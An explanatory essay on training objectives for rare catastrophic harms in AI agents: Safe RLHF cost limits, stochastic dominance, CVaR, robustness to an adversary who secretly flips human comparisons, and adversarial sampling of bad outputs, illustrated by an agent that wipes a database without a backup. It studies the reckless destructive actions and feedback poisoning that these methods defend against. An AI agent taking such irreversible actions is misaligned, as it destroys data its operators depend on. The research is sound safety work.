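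People agree more about which harms are worse than about how severe each one is. Four annotators in *DisaBench* (2026) ranked categories of harm to disabled people almost identically, but one annotator's median rating was 2 and another's was 4. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated answers on a five-point scale with good overall agreement, but for one of the four models they often disagreed at the severe end. Decision analysis depends on how severe each harm is, because an agent that knows only that losing a database is worse than losing an hour can't tell whether saving the hour is worth a 1 in 1,000 risk of losing the database.

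### When the calculation may be wrong

Suppose the developer has found a value for p, and it is reassuringly tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, object that such a figure is only the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. They write the full probability as

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. In their example, a report puts a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a chance of 1 in 1,000. The second term is then one in a million. The true estimate is a thousand times the report's, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

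If anything, their figure of 1 in 1,000 for a flaw is too low. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and hospital studies imply that staff get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. Their main example is the safety of particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. One collider ran for five years before two researchers noticed a significant gap in its safety argument. The argument had overlooked that people could only observe a planet that had survived.

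Suppose the developer calculates that the risk on the server is 1 in 10 million, but there is a 1-in-100 chance that the calculation is flawed, perhaps because it assumes copies that don't exist. If it is flawed, the risk is 1 in 1,000. The possible flaw alone therefore contributes a risk of 1 in 100,000. Skipping the backup was worth 0.99 units at the calculated risk, but making the backup is very slightly better once the possible flaw is included.

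The total cannot fall below the second term, however small the calculated risk. Adding another independent argument lowers this minimum. If each argument has a 1-in-100 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000.

| Calculated risk | Usable estimate with one argument | Usable estimate with two independent arguments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
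| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 99,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 99,000 | 1 in 5 million |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

One objection is that uncertainty should be as likely to lower an estimate as to raise it. Ord and colleagues agree in general, but when a calculated risk is already almost zero, almost any other value is higher. Another objection is that the reasoning would forbid everything, because nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will end the world. They answer that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. By the same reasoning, an agent doesn't have to refuse to touch any file. But it should still back up files before deleting them, because there is an obvious way for deletion to destroy data and no comparable way for copying to do so.

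They also allow for the possibility that their own argument is wrong. Even if there were a 90% chance that it was wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the 10% chance that it was right would raise the overall estimate to about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

The weakest point is P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails, which Ord and colleagues admit is usually close to a guess. The method therefore still depends on people's judgments of small probabilities. But the guess is about a chance such as 1 in 1,000 instead of one in a billion, and a developer can test it on a server, unlike in a collider. If the calculation were flawed and the risk really were 1 in 1,000, then 3,000 deletions would have a 95% chance of revealing a loss. If all 3,000 go well, the chance of a flaw falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 2,000, and the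 floor falls to about 1 in 2 million.

Such a trial is worth doing early, on data that somebody has copied, because one flawed calculation affects every deletion that relies on it.

### Judging disasters that nobody has seen

Separation also assumes that evaluators can say how bad a harm is, although most of them have never experienced it. *Farsight* (2024) gives some reason to doubt this. Three raters scored the likelihood and severity of harms that people had imagined AI applications causing, and they barely agreed (kappa was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity). Imagined harms are often vague, which may explain much of the disagreement. In van der Gaag and colleagues' study, oncologists couldn't picture a hundred rare patients, but they did much better when a written description reminded them of patients they had treated. By the same logic, an administrator who has rebuilt a company's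 records after a loss is a better judge of that harm than a contractor who has only read about it.

A developer can also simulate the harm and ask people to judge it. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, did this for a car-racing game. They trained a simulator on recordings of past drives, and a person then drove in it for a few minutes, free to run onto the grass or hit other cars. People compared pairs of clips from these drives and gave a reason for each choice, such as that one clip was unsafe. The researchers trained a reward model on the answers, and the agent used it with the simulator to plan its driving. An earlier system, ReQueST, also collected feedback on simulated behaviour, but people had to wait while it computed each new batch of clips.

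Adding safety reasons could make the agent significantly safer, but sometimes reduced its performance. The reasons change the training target, which in an example from Kazantzidis and colleagues is 75% for an ordinary preference and 100% for one based on safety. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 75% target implies a gap of 1.1 units, while a 100% target implies an infinite gap. The fitted severity of a crash therefore depends on the details of training, as does that of the wiped database when every evaluator rejects it. Their system also allows different weights for different reasons, which can rank a collision as worse than a pothole but could not easily make it 100,000 times as bad.

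For the server, the developer could stage a disaster by deleting the database from a copy of a real company's system and asking evaluators to repair it. They would then find out how many hours the loss takes to repair instead of imagining it. The developer would have to keep these staged losses out of any estimate of p, because people wreck simulated servers on purpose far more often than an agent would wreck a real one by accident.

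## Training objectives that give weight to rare harms

Suppose a reward model learns a loss of 7.2 units for wiping a database, instead of 100,000, because nearly every evaluator rejects that action. Training that only raises the average reward will then produce a reckless agent. Training could instead put a separate limit on harm or give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Whether either change makes up for weak feedback depends on how much the new objective relies on the size of the learned loss.

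### A separate limit on harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) scored harm separately from helpfulness. Crowdworkers compared chatbot answers once for helpfulness and once for harmfulness, and labelled each answer safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm. The helpfulness comparisons trained a reward model. The harmfulness comparisons trained a cost model, which gives higher numbers to more harmful answers. The safety labels set the cost model's zero point, so that a positive cost means "unsafe".

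Crowdworkers agreed with one another more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69% and 67% of the time, respectively) than when they gave a single overall preference (62%).

Training then solves this problem:

maximise average reward, subject to average cost + d ≤ 0

Here d is a safety margin that the developer chooses. In practice, training subtracts λ × cost from the reward. The multiplier λ rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls once it is under. After three rounds, the share of harmful answers on the test questions had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%. This is a large reduction in a common harm, but about 1 in 41 answers was still harmful.

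Dai and colleagues first wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less. They limited the average cost instead, because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee anything about every possible answer. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, object that low costs can then offset high ones. Suppose leaving a server tidy has a cost of −1, wiping a database has a cost of 7.2, and the limit d is zero. An agent could wipe the database in 12% of its runs, leave the server tidy in the rest, and still meet the limit.

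The average only partly explains this. If the cost model assigned the wiped database its true cost of 100,000, the same limit would allow only about one disaster in 100,000 runs.

With a limit, unlike a fixed penalty, the developer can choose an acceptable rate of disasters without knowing how bad each one is. If the cost model assigns a cost of 0 to a tidy server and 7.2 to a wiped database, capping the average cost at 0.000072 allows one disaster in 100,000 runs, and training raises λ as far as needed to meet the cap. But the cost model would have to be extraordinarily accurate, because even small errors in its scores for ordinary clean-ups would far exceed the cap. The one that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds matched the crowdworkers' safety labels for 86% of test answers.

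*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical test on separate data to check that the average cost is probably under its limit. The test guards against a lucky sample, but it still uses learned costs, so an unsafe model can pass if those costs are too low for disasters.

### Comparing whole distributions

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the limit on average cost with a comparison between the new model and a reference model, normally the one from before safety training. The comparison uses first-order stochastic dominance, which counts the new model as safer if, for every level of cost, it is no more likely than the reference to exceed that level.

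Strict dominance requires only a ranking of the harms. If the cost model ranks a wiped database as the worst outcome, the new agent must not wipe databases more often than the reference agent. This holds whether the score is 7.2 or 100,000, so saturation does no damage here. However, the reference agent may already be reckless, and the rule gives no way to decide how much time is worth spending to make disasters rarer still.

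Strict dominance is hard to train for, so Chittepu and colleagues use a looser condition:

average over q of max(0, Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q)) ≥ κ

Q(q) is the cost that a fraction q of a model's answers stay at or below, and κ is the required improvement, which Chittepu and colleagues set to 10. The formula adds up the improvements and ignores anything that gets worse. A model that lowered the cost of 99.9% of its answers by 10.02 would score above 10 and pass, however bad the remaining 0.1% became. Chittepu and colleagues report that such deteriorations typically shrink towards zero by the end of training. They also let the developer give more weight to the costly end of the distribution. But this version again depends on the size of the gaps, and so on the cost model's numbers, which come from the same Bradley–Terry fit as before.

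They tested several weightings on a model with 3 billion parameters.

| Training method | Answers that the cost model rated safe |
|---|---|
| No safety training | 55% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% |
| Dominance, all costs weighted equally | 92% |
| Dominance, weight on the worst 10% | 97% |
| Dominance, weight near the 90th percentile only | 88% |

The figures of 92% and 88% varied by 5 and 10 percentage points, respectively, between training runs. The cost model that rated the answers was also used in training, which favours any method that optimises it well. When GPT-4o-mini judged answers to a separate set of harmful requests, the version focused on the worst 10% beat Safe RLHF 28.6% of the time, lost 24.9%, and tied otherwise. That difference is smaller than the variation between runs.

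### The worst 1% of results

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average result over the worst given fraction of cases, α. If α is 1%, the developer ignores the best 99% of results and averages the rest. Chaudhary and colleagues write it as

CVaR_α(R) = E[R | R ≤ q_α]

where R is the result and q_α is the cut-off for the worst α. This works when results vary smoothly. On the server, nearly every clean-up without a backup saves exactly ten minutes, so the cut-off is that ordinary result, and "at or below the cut-off" includes everything. The formula then gives the plain average. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, use a version that handles ties:

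CVaR_α(R) = max over η of { η − (1/α) × E[max(0, η − R)] }

The best η is the cut-off, and the second term is the average shortfall below it, divided by α.

Suppose skipping the backup gains 1 unit and has a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing 100,000. The average is zero, since this is the break-even probability. For the worst 1%, the best η is 1, and the result is

1 − (1/0.01) × (1/100,000) × 100,000 = 1 − 100 = −99

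The disaster's weight has risen a hundredfold, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. If the reward model has learned a loss of only 7.2, the same calculation gives

1 − (1/0.01) × (1/100,000) × 7.2 = 1 − 0.0072 = 0.9928

The agent still skips the backup. CVaR has multiplied the disaster's contribution by 100, but there was almost nothing to multiply.

Using CVaR in this example is the same as multiplying the loss by 1/α, as long as the disaster's probability is below α. The table shows the highest risk at which the agent would skip the backup.

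| Objective | Learned loss of 100,000 | Learned loss of 7.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 7 |
| Worst 10% | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 72 |
| Worst 1% | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 720 |
| Worst 0.0072% | 1 in 1.4 billion | 1 in 100,000 |

In the bottom row, the objective exactly cancels the error in the learned loss. But the 0.0072% comes from dividing 7.2 by 100,000, so the developer has to know the true loss to choose it, and could then correct the reward instead.

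A single multiplier also can't correct the relative size of different harms. Suppose one method of tidying has a 1-in-1,000 chance of wiping the database, and an equally fast one has a 1-in-500 chance of losing four hours of work, a loss of 24 units. Every evaluator would prefer a tidy server to either harm, so the reward model assigns each harm a loss of 7.2. The true expected losses are 100 units for the first method and 0.048 for the second, but the learned ones are 0.0072 and 0.0144, so the agent picks the method that could wipe the database. Averaging over the worst 1% of outcomes raises the learned losses to 0.72 and 1.44, and the agent makes the same choice.

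*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) limits the CVaR of the cost, which is the average over the worst runs, instead of the average over all runs. If a disaster has a learned cost of 7.2, limiting the average cost of the worst 1% of runs to 0.1 would allow one disaster in 7,200 runs.

CVaR also needs scores that vary with the outcome. If a reward model scores a deletion command before the outcome is known, it gives the same score to the run that wipes the database and to the runs that don't, so the run that wipes it never appears among the worst results. The developer therefore has to score what happened on the server as well as what the agent wrote.

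Even then, the objective can give weight to a disaster only if one occurs during training. Chaudhary and colleagues estimate the worst results from the lowest-scoring part of each batch. In a batch of 1,000 clean-ups, the worst 1% is ten runs. If disasters happen once in 100,000 runs, 99% of batches contain none, and the ten lowest-scoring runs are just the slowest or untidiest. The agent then learns to avoid slow clean-ups, and may skip backups to save time.

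### What happened when researchers trained on the worst cases

Chaudhary and colleagues trained the small language model GPT-2 to finish film reviews in a positive tone. They trained on whole batches at first, so that the model could learn from good examples, then gradually narrowed training to the lowest-scoring reviews. On the most negative openings, the average sentiment score was −2.61 before training, −1.16 after standard RLHF and −0.44 after training on the worst cases. The trained model was slightly worse at predicting real positive reviews, which is a common test of fluency.

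A method like this fixes α during training. Liu and colleagues built one model with an adjustable α, so that a hospital could choose a stricter setting than a novelist. They added a small network that changes some of the model's parameters according to the chosen α and increases the parameter count by about 1%. They trained the model at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, then tested it at values in between. On a safety task at α = 0.2, it scored 8.54, compared with 8.58 for a model trained for that setting. Putting the desired α in the prompt of an untrained model gave a score of only 0.98.

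This is good evidence that a developer can adjust caution after training. But the strictest setting in training was the worst 10%, which multiplies a rare disaster's weight by only ten. Most of the scores also came from automatic reward or cost models, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge are imperfect substitutes for human judgment. They had no general rule for choosing α, but note that studies of energy systems often try values from 0.1 to 0.01.

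### Errors about bad results count for more

Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, show why CVaR makes mistakes in the comparisons more damaging. They write it as a weighted average:

CVaR_α(R) = min over w of E[w × R], where 0 ≤ w ≤ 1/α and E[w] = 1

The minimum puts as much weight as possible on the worst results, up to 1/α times their weight in an ordinary average. With α = 1%, a result can count up to 100 times as much, and any error in its learned reward is multiplied by the same factor.

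Suppose mistaken comparisons lead the reward model to assign a harmless warning message the same loss as a wiped database, 7.2 units. The message appears in one clean-up in 500, so it adds 0.0144 units to the ordinary average loss, too little to change the agent's choice. It adds 1.44 units to the average over the worst 1% of outcomes, which outweighs the ten minutes saved, so the agent gives up a good method. The false alarm counts 200 times as much as the real disaster in the earlier calculation because it is 200 times as common and is assigned the same loss.

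Ni and Lai study an adversary who secretly reverses up to C of the comparisons over K rounds of training. They prove a limit on the total regret, meaning how much worse the agent does than the best possible one. Leaving out smaller terms, it grows in proportion to

(d/κ) × √(K/α) + d × C/(κ × α)

Here d is the number of features in the reward model, and κ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward gaps into choices. Going from the ordinary average to the worst 1% multiplies the first term, which comes from ordinary noise, by 10 and the second term, which comes from the reversed comparisons, by 100.

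The proof requires κ to be above zero, but saturation pushes it towards zero. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the slope is 0.25 for two equally good options but only 0.00075 for a gap of 7.2 units, which makes the limit on regret about 335 times looser. A gap of 100,000 units would make the limit useless. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the worst harms, although the actual regret could be much lower than the limit.

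Their remedy gives less weight to comparisons of unfamiliar kinds, where one false answer could shift the reward estimate most. In a simulation where an adversary reversed 20 of 6,000 comparisons (0.33%) and α was 0.2, average regret was between 2,603 and 2,700, depending on how the adversary chose its targets, compared with 5,367 to 5,505 for a version that weighted all comparisons equally. The simulated evaluators were otherwise ideal. Real evaluators who can't see a small risk would be wrong far more often, and mostly in the same direction. The remedy could also make rare harms harder to learn, because the first truthful report of a new kind of disaster is an unfamiliar comparison too and would get less weight.

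### Making bad outputs common in training

Reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the model produces it, so as training succeeds and bad outputs become rarer, there are fewer chances to reduce them further. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, address this by training a second model to produce the outputs that the first should avoid. The second model resembles the altered copies that Yang and colleagues use to estimate how often a model does something rare, but its bad outputs are used for training.

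The second model aims to produce each output y with probability proportional to

p(y) × exp(−β × r(y))

where p(y) is the first model's probability of y, r(y) is its reward, and β controls how strongly the search favours low rewards. Each training step raises the first model's average reward as usual and also lowers the probability of the bad outputs that the second model found.

Zhao and colleagues first tried this on two-token completions of "This man is a", which are short enough that they could calculate the exact probability of an offensive word. Ordinary training reduced that probability quickly at first, then barely at all. The new method kept reducing it to a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward.

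They then trained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts, counting an output as bad if its reward fell below a fixed threshold. For the larger model, the method gave a better trade-off between average performance and the rate of bad outputs than the alternatives. For the smaller one, it did so where bad outputs were already rare. The method made half as many updates to the main model as the alternatives, because the second model used the rest of the samples. Each test used 50,000 outputs for the smaller model and 10,000 for the larger one, so the results provide little evidence about failures as rare as one in a million, even when averaged over several training runs.

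In the server example, this method depends less than CVaR on the size of the learned loss. Suppose the reward model is given the outcomes and scores a wiped database 7.2 units below a tidy server. With β = 1, the second model is trained to multiply the odds of a wiped database relative to a tidy server by exp(7.2), or about 1,300. A 1-in-100,000 disaster then becomes about a 1-in-76 event, common enough to train on. A loss of 7.2 is large enough for finding disasters but far too small for deciding how much to give up to avoid them.

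The search fails if the reward model doesn't give the bad action a low score. In the earlier clean-up example, 1% of the commands are hasty and skip a safety check, but the reward model scores them 2 and the careful ones 1. The second model then produces hasty commands 0.37% of the time instead of 1%, and the extra training lowers the probability of careful commands more than that of hasty ones.

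Zhao and colleagues acknowledge other limits. When they allowed the main model to move further from its original behaviour, training took longer, and ordinary methods with the full number of updates did better. If the starting model almost never misbehaves, the second model may have too little to learn from. The second model is also harmful by design, so a capable version would be dangerous if someone stole it.

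### The price of caution

Caution in the objective is different from accuracy about what people value. An evaluator may correctly value the database at 100,000 units and want the agent to act on the average outcome. If the developer trains on the worst 1% of outcomes anyway, the agent behaves as if the database were worth 10 million. When the risk is one in a million, the agent makes needless backups, which waste about 70 years of one person's working time over a million deletions.

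In experiments, giving more weight to harm also reduced performance on other measures, though by very different amounts. Dai and colleagues found that fixed weights of 5 or more on harm made answers less harmful but also less helpful. In tests by Chittepu and colleagues, the version focused on the worst 10% was less helpful than Safe RLHF. In Liu and colleagues' film-review task, a model trained on the worst 10% scored 0.79 on the worst 80%, compared with 0.91 for a model trained on the worst 80%, but scores varied by about 0.25 between runs. On their safety task, the same mismatch lowered the score by only 0.07, from 9.21 to 9.14. Training on the worst 90% and measuring the worst 20% lowered it much more, from 8.58 to 5.57.

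The effect of CVaR also depends on whether the developer applies it to each deletion or to the total. At a risk of one in a million, skipping one backup has a CVaR of −9 units at α = 1%, so the agent should make the backup. Over a million deletions with independent accidents, the worst 1% of totals include about 4.4 lost databases on average, but skipping the backups still yields an average net gain of about 556,000 units in those cases.

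The answer changes if accidents share a cause. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of a hidden fault that destroys data in one of every 1,000 deletions, and no risk otherwise. The average result is the same as before, but the worst 1% of totals now include the cases with about 1,000 lost databases, and the CVaR of the total is about −9 million units. A developer especially worried about many losses at once has a good reason to use CVaR on the total, even when every value in the reward model is correct.
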